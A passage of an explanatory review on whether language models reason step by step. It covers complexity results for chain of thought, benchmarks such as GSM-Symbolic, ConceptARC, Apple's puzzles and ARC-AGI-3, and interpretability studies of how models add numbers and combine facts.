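If the number of tokens may grow as any fixed power of n, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. They can write out the steps of any program that runs within such a time limit, and an ordinary computer can run the transformer, so neither can do more than the other. (The results for linear and longer chains assume a slight change to how the network rescales its vectors.)

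Li and colleagues obtained a similar result using circuits. A transformer that writes T tokens can evaluate any circuit with T gates, roughly by writing the output of one gate at a time and looking back to find the inputs of the next. Guhao Feng and colleagues, in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023), proved that a transformer of constant size can evaluate arithmetic expressions and solve systems of linear equations by writing out the steps. A transformer with a fixed number of layers that answers directly would have to grow faster than any fixed power of the problem's length, again assuming that TC0 and NC1 differ.

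Complexity theory therefore gives no reason to think that a model with a long enough chain of thought is weaker than an ordinary computer. Some problems may be too hard for the model, but they would be too hard for other programs too. Fortnow's example is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a way to do this that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300.

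Højer accepts that chain of thought makes a model strictly more expressive, but he describes the benefit as more accurate inference over the training data. That description leaves out the step-by-step computation that the theorems are about. In the five-cup game, the written positions let the model base each step on the result of the previous one, even if the sequence of swaps appears in no training text. Whether a trained model uses its written steps this way is a separate question, and experiments with meaningless filler tokens provide some evidence on it.

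### Loops and continuous thoughts

A model can also gain sequential steps without writing anything. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. Nikunj Saunshi and colleagues proved in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) that such a model can simulate T steps of a chain of thought with T loops.

Some problems need far fewer loops than written steps. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) that a depth proportional to log n is enough for the five-cup game and graph connectivity. In the cup game, a network can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, which turns 1,024 swaps into 512 rearrangements, then 256, and so on until one remains after ten rounds.

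The same method shows how little the TC0 theorem restricts a particular large model. If each round took four layers, a 100-layer network could run 25 rounds, enough for about 33 million swaps. If TC0 and NC1 differ, a fixed network must fail once the game is long enough, but the failure may come at lengths no user will ever try. The number of layers is probably not why a current model loses track after 50 swaps.

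Continuous-thought models feed a vector back into the network after each pass instead of a chosen token. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while a vector contains thousands of numbers. In *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025), Hanlin Zhu and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer using such vectors can determine whether one place in a directed graph can be reached from another. It keeps all the places it has reached so far in one vector and extends every route at once. It needs as many steps as the graph's diameter, the length of the longest of the shortest routes between two places. The best construction they knew of for written tokens and a fixed number of layers needs a number of steps proportional to the square of the number of places, though a better one may exist.

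### What training finds

These constructions prove only that suitable parameters exist. Researchers choose the parameters by hand, and training on examples may never produce them. Feng and colleagues tested this by training small transformers on their tasks. Models with three layers learned to write out correct solutions almost perfectly, while models that had to answer directly typically failed, even with five layers. These results matched the theory. But Pan and colleagues report that the amount of data a model needs to learn k silent steps grows exponentially with k, although starting with easy examples reduces it considerably. A network might therefore have enough layers for a long computation and never learn it.

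The theorems also require a correct answer to every input, including the hardest. However, if most of the street networks in a test have a short route between the two places, a model can score well by searching only a few streets ahead. Fortnow makes a similar point about P and NP, which could differ even if neural nets work well on the problems people care about.

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, examined whether a continuous-thought model that could work step by step does so. They trained a three-layer transformer to repeatedly multiply the current number by the next input, add 1 and keep the remainder after division by 50. During training the model also learned to write out the steps, but in the tests it had only six vectors to work in before answering.

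With two operations, the researchers could read the intermediate result from the vectors. When they blocked the answer position from attending to the vectors and the markers around them, accuracy fell to 3.8%, so the model was relying on them. With three operations, the model formed both intermediate results. From four operations on, the researchers could reliably find only the last one or two. For up to seven operations, lack of space does not explain this, because the six vectors could hold one intermediate result each.

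The arithmetic allowed a shortcut because many different histories lead to the same number, so a model can often ignore the early inputs and work out the answer from the last few. If the next input is 10, for example, starting from 7, 12 or 17 gives 71, 121 or 171, all of which leave a remainder of 21. When the divisor is prime, multiplying by anything except zero keeps different numbers different, so the whole history matters. Liang and Pan found that accuracy dropped with prime divisors and that the intermediate results largely disappeared from the vectors. The model had learned a method that depended on how much of the history it could ignore, and it did not switch to the full step-by-step procedure when the problem required it.

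## Tests that change the problem or make it harder

Liang and Pan trained their own small model and could look inside it. Most researchers who study ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini can only send questions and read the answers, so they design questions to test whether a model is using a general method or memory. Some tests change a problem so that it needs the same reasoning but a memorised answer or a familiar pattern no longer helps. Others keep the rules of a puzzle fixed and increase the number of steps. If accuracy drops, the model may lack the method, or the change may have made the problem harder in a way the researchers did not intend. Most of the arguments about these tests are about the second possibility.

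### New numbers, new rules and missing answers

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 familiar tasks with one unusual assumption. One task was addition in base 9, where a column carries at nine instead of ten, so 27 + 62 = 100. The method is the same in every base, but nearly all the sums on the internet are in base 10. GPT-4 got almost all two-digit sums right in base 10 and far fewer in base 9.

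In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 questions from the GSM8K benchmark into templates so that a program could vary the names and numbers. Most models scored lower on the variants. In a harder version, the researchers added an irrelevant remark to each question. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit small. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, yet some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Such remarks cut accuracy by up to 65%, and even o1-preview, the early release of OpenAI's first reasoning model, lost about 17 percentage points.

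Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, tested 16 models on multiple-choice questions in which they had replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". Suppose a question asks for the capital of Australia and offers Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth. With Canberra replaced, a model has to reject all three remaining cities, and one that picks the option it associates most strongly with the question will choose Sydney. Accuracy fell by 10% to 93%, depending on the model. Several large models did worse than random guessing, so they must have tended to prefer a wrong option to the right one.

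Models with special training for reasoning lost much less accuracy, while a model's size was a poor predictor of its loss. The models scored slightly higher on a private set of questions than on the public MMLU benchmark, so prior exposure does not explain their scores in general. But they lost more accuracy on the public questions when the right option was missing, which suggests that they had memorised some of them. Part of the drop may reflect gaps in knowledge rather than memorisation or poor logic, because rejecting three options takes firmer knowledge than recognising one. A student who only half remembers that Canberra is Australia's capital would also find the question harder with the right option missing.

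### Right answers from unintended rules

Melanie Mitchell's group studied whether models get right answers by using the rules the puzzle designers intended. The puzzles came from ConceptARC, a simpler relative of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) that François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC has 480 tasks built around 16 ideas, such as "inside and outside". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) describes an early test in which people solved 91% of the tasks and GPT-4 solved 25%.

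In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave the tasks to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and asked for the rule as well as the finished grid. With the grids written out as text, o3 solved 77.1% of the tasks. People solved 73% on their first attempt, a stricter measure than the one used for the earlier 91% figure.

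The text version replaces each colour with an arbitrary number from 0 to 9. In one task, a human participant's rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number and remove the first two. That rule worked on the examples but gave the wrong answer for the new grid. In another task, the solver had to pick out the colour in the middle. Claude instead found the numbers that appeared least often and chose the second smallest of them, which happened to be right.

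When o3 could also run Python code, about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for people. The human figure may be too low, because the team could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct grids. People also worked from pictures, where colours have no numbers to sort, so they could not use some of the models' shortcuts. And a model may not have used the rule it wrote down, although the rule matched its grid in over 90% of the cases the team examined. Even so, the study shows that o3's score overstated how often it had found the intended idea, though not that o3 mostly relied on shortcuts.

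A model can solve a single grid in such puzzles with a rule that only happens to work. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) therefore wrote a program that generates new tasks, and tested recent open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) on 1,600 of them, with ten test grids each. The best model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right, but every model solved all ten grids in fewer than 24% of the tasks. The models must often have solved only some of the grids in a task, either because their rule only partly worked or because they made mistakes in applying the right rule. Inside the networks, however, tasks that involve the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, produced similar patterns of activation even when their rules differed a lot. That suggests the models had formed some general abstractions.

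### Apple's four puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) made problems longer instead of rewording them. They had noticed that models did worse on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, although human contestants did better. The models had perhaps seen the older problems in training, so the team chose four puzzles whose size they could set and whose every move a simulator could check.

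- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a line with one empty space, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
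- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order.

The team mainly compared models that write a long chain of thought with closely related models that do not. They ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3. They took 25 samples from each model at each puzzle size, with a limit of 64,000 tokens. Some tests also used OpenAI's o3-mini.

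On small puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium ones, the chain of thought helped. On large ones, both kinds of model scored close to zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to fall sharply at seven or eight disks.

As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models at first wrote longer chains of thought. Near the point of collapse, where one would expect still more effort, they began to write shorter ones, although most were well below the token limit. On easy puzzles, they often found the solution early and then went on to try wrong ones.

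In another experiment the team put an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out. Their accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Shojaee and colleagues took this as evidence that the models have trouble executing logical steps as well as finding them. The software engineer Sean Goedecke was unsurprised, because the algorithm appears often in training data and the models already know it. The Apple team replied that an algorithm also did not help with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle. But the algorithm they supplied for that puzzle is a trial-and-error search that tries possible moves and backs up from dead ends. Following it step by step could take far more steps than the solution itself, so this experiment does not test execution separately from search.

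Solution length also cannot explain why the results varied from puzzle to puzzle. Claude almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, which would mean that familiarity mattered more than the number of steps.

### Which failures the replies explain

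The best-known reply appeared the same month. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which Claude Opus largely wrote, argued that the models had run out of space. A move in the Tower of Hanoi takes about 10 tokens to write, so a full solution needs

tokens ≈ 10 × (2^n − 1)

Solving the Tower of Hanoi with 12 disks takes 4,095 moves, or about 41,000 tokens, which fits within the 64,000-token limit. A thirteenth disk raises this to 8,191 moves, or about 82,000 tokens, and exceeds the limit. Any failure at 13 disks or more is therefore not evidence about whether a model can reason, and the Apple team removed those cases when they revised the study.

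The token limit does not explain the collapse at eight disks, where the list of 255 moves takes only about 2,550 tokens. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, add 10,000 to 20,000 tokens for the chain of thought on moderately hard puzzles, but even the higher figure would bring the total to little more than a third of the limit. They wrongly say that a limit near 13 disks matches the failures Apple reported. According to Shojaee and colleagues, the first error typically came around move 40 or 50 with eight disks, and around move 100 out of 1,023 with ten. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) describes a later test of the same puzzle in which no answer reached the 30,000-token limit.

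Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models choose to stop. One model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". That could explain unfinished lists and perhaps the shorter chains of thought, but not wrong moves near the start. He also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. In a few trials, they nearly always wrote a correct one, in under 5,000 tokens. The models could evidently give the method, but Apple was testing whether they could carry it out.

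The essay *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* complains that evaluators often overlook mundane explanations. One candidate is the accumulation of small slips. If a model gets each move right with probability p, the chance that it makes m moves without an error is

P = p^m

Khan and colleagues calculate that a model with p = 0.9999 would complete the 8,191 moves for 13 disks only 44% of the time. But a constant error rate doesn't fit Apple's results for smaller towers. Suppose that "near-perfect" accuracy with five disks means 95% over 31 moves. At the same error rate, the model should solve eight disks with probability

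0.95^(255/31) ≈ 0.66

In fact it almost never did, so the error rate per move must have risen with the number of disks, even though each move requires only a trivial decision. Random token choice didn't cause this either, because DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed at eight disks when the software always took the most probable token.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on the Tower of Hanoi without requiring long answers. The model gave a few moves at a time, and each new request started from the position it had reached. In ten trials at each size, it still failed consistently from about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle at four disks and often made legal moves back and forth without progress. Answer length therefore can't be the only reason that reasoning models of 2025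 failed at the puzzle. The theorems on chains of thought imply that a transformer can write out a procedure like the one that solves it, so the weakness probably lay in what these models had learned.

The River Crossing results had a more serious flaw. Apple had tested puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three people, and had marked the models wrong for not solving them. Lawsen pointed out that those puzzles have no solution. The team kept only puzzles with fewer than six pairs in their revised study, and described the reason as a shift in the puzzle's dynamics. They maintain that their main finding stands because most models fail with three or more pairs.

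Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable versions, and it reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four. That is easier than it sounds, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others over one pair at a time, repeating a single pattern for 197 crossings. Five pairs with a boat for three were much harder for the model, because few sequences work and none follows an obvious pattern. It had little trouble with boats for two, which can take at most three pairs across. Apple's models had mostly failed at three pairs, so that failure doesn't generalize to all reasoning models, even those of 2025.

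Khan and colleagues, who work at the drug company Pfizer, argue that Apple measured an "agentic gap", meaning how much worse a model does when it has to work without tools. Without code, OpenAI's o4-mini called some solvable river-crossing puzzles "logically impossible". With Python, it solved a puzzle with 20 pairs after a simulation exposed a mistake in its first plan. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, also had Python but ran a faulty plan and missed the error. Shojaee and colleagues reply that a teacher who sets an exam on integration does not want students to use software that integrates for them. That is a fair answer if the question is what a model can do in its chain of thought, but someone who wants the puzzle solved will care more about the result with tools.

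Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that models from GPT-5.5 on do not have this weakness, and that it would be interesting to rerun the tests. The magazine gives no data for this. Subbarao Kambhampati thinks Apple found how far a model can follow steps that resemble its training, and that later models can go further but in most cases still haven't learned the algorithm. If either is right, a newer model should solve the puzzle with eight disks. To tell the two explanations apart, one would have to test whether the model fails at some larger size that still fits within its token limit.

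### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 provides better evidence about the models of 2026. It is a set of turn-based games launched in March 2026 by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC benchmarks. The player gets no instructions and has to find out by experiment what the controls do, how objects behave and what counts as winning. About 500 members of the public tried the games before the launch, and people can solve all of them. A model's score depends on whether it completes the levels and how many actions it needs compared with people.

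In spring 2026 the leading models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes two ways they failed. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to adopt a false theory of a game and act on it aggressively. GPT-5.5 produced more ideas but seldom settled on one. In a game about reflection, it identified the mirror effect but then moved on to comparisons with Tetris, Frogger and Pong.

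Claude Opus 5 later reached 30.2%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that uses OpenAI's system for managing context, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes. OpenAI's system also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's context management |
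|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The gap is 36 percentage points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort. The model and the games are the same, so the difference must come from what Astra can carry forward. Its main difficulty was preserving what it had already worked out, though someone who saw only the standard scores might have concluded that it was poor at exploring or planning. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should manage with its own notes, and the standard harness allows a like-for-like comparison between companies. But people playing the games also remember their earlier thoughts without writing them down, so the higher score is arguably the fairer comparison with human players.

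With OpenAI's context management, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected this measure to keep separating people from AI. In the standard harness, Astra's notes included its own shorthand for object positions and plans of several moves. One note, from frame 708 of a game, records the turn number and the player's position and direction. The result gives Bubeck's claim some indirect support. It does not test the Tower of Hanoi, but a model that loses its place after 50 moves would be unlikely to do so well. ARC Prize says the games are deterministic and tightly bounded, unlike most of the real world, and does not consider Astra AGI.

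Some researchers make similar claims for systems that generate video. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), Thaddäus Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave the company's Veo 3 a picture of a maze and asked for a video of a path through it. On five-by-five mazes, at least one of ten videos was correct 78% of the time, against 14% for the earlier Veo 2. The team compares the frames of a video to the steps in a chain of thought. However, a model that got only one video in seven right would reach about 79% on the same ten-attempt measure. Veo also uses a language model to rewrite prompts, and that model could in principle have solved the mazes, although the team found that Gemini alone could not reliably solve them from the picture. In *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025), Ziyu Guo and colleagues found that Veo 3 kept short stretches of video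 consistent but did poorly on long chains of cause and effect and on abstract logic.

### Where failures and successes come from

A model can find the right rule and still score low. When Beger and colleagues showed the ConceptARC tasks as images and let the models run Python, o3 produced the right grid in 29.2% of tasks but stated the intended rule in 40.0%. For Gemini the figures were 5.8% and 23.5%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, so many of their failures came from reading the picture or drawing the answer. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey by Peiyang Song, Pengrui Han and Noah Goodman, distinguishes three kinds of failure: those that stem from the models' basic design, those specific to certain applications, and those that appear only when the wording changes a little. A single test seldom shows which kind has occurred. Other researchers made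 progress in the dispute over Apple's study by varying one condition at a time, such as the length of the answer, the use of tools or the size of the boat.

High scores are also ambiguous, because developers can train models on similar tasks. ARC Prize keeps some of its games private, which prevents models from memorising them, but developers can still train models on games of the same type. Beger and colleagues found preliminary signs that models had adapted too closely to the number codes normally used for colours in the first two ARC benchmarks. Conversely, Goedecke argues that reasoning models' poor results on Apple's toy puzzles may reveal little about their reasoning elsewhere, because companies had trained these models on mathematics and code. Outsiders cannot determine how much training on similar tasks affected a commercial model's scores, because they do not know what was in the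 training data. Researchers who train a model from scratch, as a group at Arizona State University did, know what data they used, but such models are far smaller than the ones people use.

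## What can be seen inside the network

Researchers who have a model's parameters can record every number the network computes while it answers a question. They can also change some of those numbers partway through and see whether the answer changes. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, and Anthropic has done it with several versions of Claude. The numbers are hard to interpret because one forward pass through a large model produces millions of them, none of them labeled. Interpretability is the study of what they mean.

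### Reading activations and changing them

The network keeps one vector for each position in the text, and every layer adds to it. This running total is called the residual stream. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an introduction to recent work, notes that the vector usually contains several thousand numbers and that researchers often treat the residual stream as the main place where a model represents information.

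The simplest way to read the residual stream is with a probe. Take a model that answers the cafeteria problem immediately. To find out whether its vectors contain the number of apples left after lunch, a researcher collects the vectors h from many similar problems, notes the correct intermediate number z for each, and looks for weights w and a constant c such that

w · h + c ≈ z

If the formula also works on new problems, the vectors carry information about z. The network may still make no use of it.

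Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) shows that a model can use a pattern in its activations for some tasks and not others. In one experiment, Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" in its activations with the pattern for "French". Claude then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. It wasn't using the "Spanish" pattern for that task, although a probe would have found the pattern there before the swap.

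Interventions can mislead too. A strong enough push towards the word "Sacramento" will make almost any model output "Sacramento", whatever it was computing. The most convincing experiments change only an intermediate result and check whether the model gives the answer that follows from the new result.

Single neurons are poor units of analysis because most respond to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. Researchers therefore train a second network to describe the first network's activity as a combination of a few features from a very large set. A feature is a pattern of activity that often corresponds to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it".

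In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues built a replacement model in which features stand in for the network's feed-forward parts. They can trace how strongly each feature drives later ones. They developed the method on a small 18-layer model.

### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Their replacement model had 30 million features. For each prompt, they copied the attention weights from Claude, added a correction for whatever the features missed, and drew a graph of the features that contributed most to the answer. The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. The researchers tested it by changing activations in Claude itself.

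One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completed with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to favour "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that lead it to name a capital, it gave words that were not capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento".

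Claude computes an intermediate result for this prompt and uses it. Texas is not in the prompt or the answer, but replacing the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California made it answer with California's capital. Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut alongside the two steps, so a memorised link between Dallas and Austin may have contributed to the original answer.

Another experiment bears on invariance. The researchers asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts. They then replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, and Claude gave a suitable synonym in each language. At least here, the same internal steps handled all three wordings, and only the final choice of word depended on the language.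 However, the swap needed six times the normal activation, which makes the test less natural.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even there the graphs capture only a small part of what the network does. The study shows that a language model can take internal steps of this kind, but not how often it does. On the other prompts, Claude may have been using methods too diffuse to trace, or the tools may have missed the steps it took.

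### Two-hop questions without shortcuts

The Dallas question combines two facts, which researchers call hops. In symbols, the first relation r₁ (the state containing a city) takes Dallas to Texas, and the second relation r₂ (the capital of a state) takes Texas to Austin:

r₂(r₁(Dallas)) = Austin

Researchers can generate thousands of such questions and check separately whether a model knows each fact. But Dallas and Austin often appear in the same documents, so a model could link them directly.

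*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) describes a test designed to prevent models from using shortcuts. A typical question asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model has to answer at once, without first writing the intermediate answer, 1984. The test excludes questions that a model could answer from only part of the wording, and questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in the training text. When the best models knew both facts, they combined them correctly about 80% of the time if the intermediate answer was a country, but only about 5% if it was a year.

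A general procedure for combining facts should work about equally well for countries and years. The models evidently had no such procedure, because they combined some kinds of fact well and could hardly combine others at all. The Dallas question is probably one of the easier kinds, since its intermediate answer is also a place.

Failures can also come from the order in which the network does things. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) used 82,020 two-hop questions built from the database Wikidata and examined cases where a model knew both facts but failed to combine them. One question asks for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", so the network has to find John Lennon before it can find Yoko Ono. The paper found that models worked out the first hop in early layers and the second in later ones. If "John Lennon" appears too late, the remaining layers may not contain the fact about his wife.

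To test this, the researchers copied a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one, so the network had a second chance to use it. At least one such copy produced the right answer for up to 66% of the failed questions. That figure is generous because they tried many pairs of layers. Still, it suggests that a model can run out of useful layers after only two steps, long before it reaches the theoretical limits on a single pass.

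*Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) tested whether models that correctly answer a two-hop question recall both of the facts it depends on. The researchers identified neurons that help a model recall particular facts, then measured their activity during those answers. If activity was far below its level when they asked for the fact alone, they concluded that the model had not recalled it. They counted an answer as two-hop reasoning only if the model had recalled both facts, and found that models often took shortcuts instead. Boosting the neurons improved the models' answers and suppressing them made the answers worse, so recall mattered. The classification of answers as shortcuts is less certain, because a model might store the same fact in more than one place and recall it through neurons the researchers had not identified.

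### How a model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers without writing any steps. For 36 + 59, one group of features estimated that the sum was near 92. Another group detected the final digits, 6 and 9, and looked up the fact that their sum ends in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

Neither path gives the sum on its own, but together they give the right answer whenever the estimate is off by less than five, because consecutive numbers with the same last digit are ten apart. Schools teach a different method, though it also relies on memorised sums of single digits.

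When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They found no sign of this procedure in the graph. Claude had learned to explain addition from people's explanations, while training had separately shaped how it adds.

The features for addition were also active in texts that contain no plus sign. One text cited a 1995 article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal was founded ended in 9 and the volume number ends in 6, so the same lookup feature helped Claude predict a year ending in 5. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that both end in 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, so Claude was not just reproducing a memorised citation. In the prompt (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 made the answer "9" more likely but also fed into features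 for the multiplication, and Claude correctly answered 27.

The evidence from other models is less favourable. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues examined the neurons that matter most when several open-weight models do arithmetic. They found that each neuron responded to a simple numerical pattern, such as a result between 150 and 180 or an even first number, and made certain answers more likely. The models produce the right answer because many such neurons raise its probability at once. The researchers concluded that the models used a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised sums.

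In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent a number as a point on a helix, which combines the number's size with its position on several circles. On a circle with ten positions, each unit is 36 degrees. In the sum 36 + 59, the final 6 is therefore at 216 degrees and the final 9 at 324. These angles add up to 540 degrees, a full turn plus 180, which is the position of 5, the final digit of 95. The researchers proposed that the models add numbers by combining such angles, and showed through interventions that the helix affects the answers.

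The two accounts may describe the same computation at different levels, since many neurons with narrow roles could together carry out something close to a rotation. These models compute answers and use intermediate results, but their method may work for every three-digit sum and still fail on longer ones.

### Fillers and roles

A feature for Texas can show that a network represents Texas, but solving many problems also requires representing how their parts are arranged. If a network only added the vectors for the words in a sentence, its later layers would receive the same input for "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats".

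McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested a solution that one of them, Paul Smolensky, introduced in 1987. Each element of a structure, called a filler, has a vector f, and each position it can occupy, called a role, has a vector r. Binding a filler to a role means multiplying every number in f by every number in r and arranging the results in a matrix, the tensor product f ⊗ r.

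Let "cats" be (2, 1) and "dogs" be (1, 3). Let the subject role be (1, 1) and the object role (1, −1). We can leave out the verb because it is the same in both sentences. Adding the two word vectors gives (3, 4) whichever animal does the chasing. Binding each word to its role before adding gives a different matrix for each sentence. In the table, a semicolon separates the rows of a matrix.

| Sentence | Cats with their role | Dogs with their role | Sum |
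|---|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | [2, 2; 1, 1] | [1, −1; 3, −3] | [3, 1; 4, −2] |
| Dogs chase cats | [2, −2; 1, −1] | [1, 1; 3, 3] | [3, −1; 4, 2] |

The words can also be recovered from the sum. Multiplying each row of the first matrix by the subject role, (1, 1), and halving the result gives (3 + 1)/2 = 2 and (4 − 2)/2 = 1. The first sentence's subject is therefore (2, 1), the vector for "cats". The same calculation on the second matrix gives (1, 3), the vector for "dogs".

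A network's vectors don't come in this tidy form, so McCoy and colleagues allowed for a matrix W and a constant vector b that stretch, rotate and shift the result:

representation = W(Σ f ⊗ r) + b

They fitted this equation to vectors from a network, replaced those vectors with the equation's output, and checked whether the network still gave the right answers. An equation this simple can easily fail this test. For small networks trained to reverse a list of letters, it worked poorly when the roles were positions counted from the left and well when they were counted from the right.

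The team then examined seven language models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. A separately trained decoder could often reconstruct a list or sentence from the model's vector for the full stop that followed it. With suitable roles, the decoder worked about as well on vectors calculated from the equation as on the originals, and better for complicated sentences. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, its accuracy rose from 71% to 96%. McCoy and colleagues think that the model's own vectors contain the structure in a noisy form, and that the equation removes the noise.

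The decoder might have relied on structure that the language model itself does not use, so the researchers also tested GPT-OSS directly on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and English grammar. They replaced its vectors for the variable parts of the input at every layer and let it finish each task. The largest drop in average accuracy was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic.

They also edited single parts of a structure. In the sum −2 + 3 × −4, they subtracted the equation's vectors for the 3 and added those for an 8, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. Such edits worked 97.8% of the time. Moving an adjective from the object of a sentence to its subject worked 98% of the time, and moving a prepositional phrase worked 89.2% of the time. The average success rate across 31 kinds of edit was 90.3%. The researchers could usually change a word by editing only the vectors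 at that word's position. To move a word to another role, they had to edit the vectors of other words too, so the model seems to spread information about structure across the sentence.

These results are strong evidence that GPT-OSS represents who did what to whom, or which number multiplies which, and that its answers depend on these representations. They provide less evidence about intermediate results, such as the product 3 × −4 = −12. The equation adds a separate contribution from each element of the input and has no term for that product, so it describes how the model stores the problem rather than how it solves it. McCoy and colleagues say they are studying the structure of the representations, not how the network produces them. They had to supply the roles by hand, and their best results on GPT-OSS used different roles for each task.

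Another experiment tested whether the model combines fillers with roles or has a separate pattern for each pair, such as "scientist as subject". The team fitted the equation without certain pairs and then tested it on them. If the pairs had nothing in common, the equation could do no better than assign the fillers to the empty roles at random, which succeeds with probability 1/n! for n unfamiliar pairs, or one in six for three pairs. It did much better than this on every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic. That exception could be due to noise, or to the model using many separate heuristics for arithmetic.

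Networks still often handle new combinations badly. McCoy and colleagues cite an earlier study in which networks trained on sentences where "hedgehog" was only ever the subject made mistakes when it was the object. They suggest that a network may develop orderly representations only for combinations that appeared in its training. A model with orderly representations of familiar problems may therefore still fail on unfamiliar ones.

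### Rhymes chosen in advance

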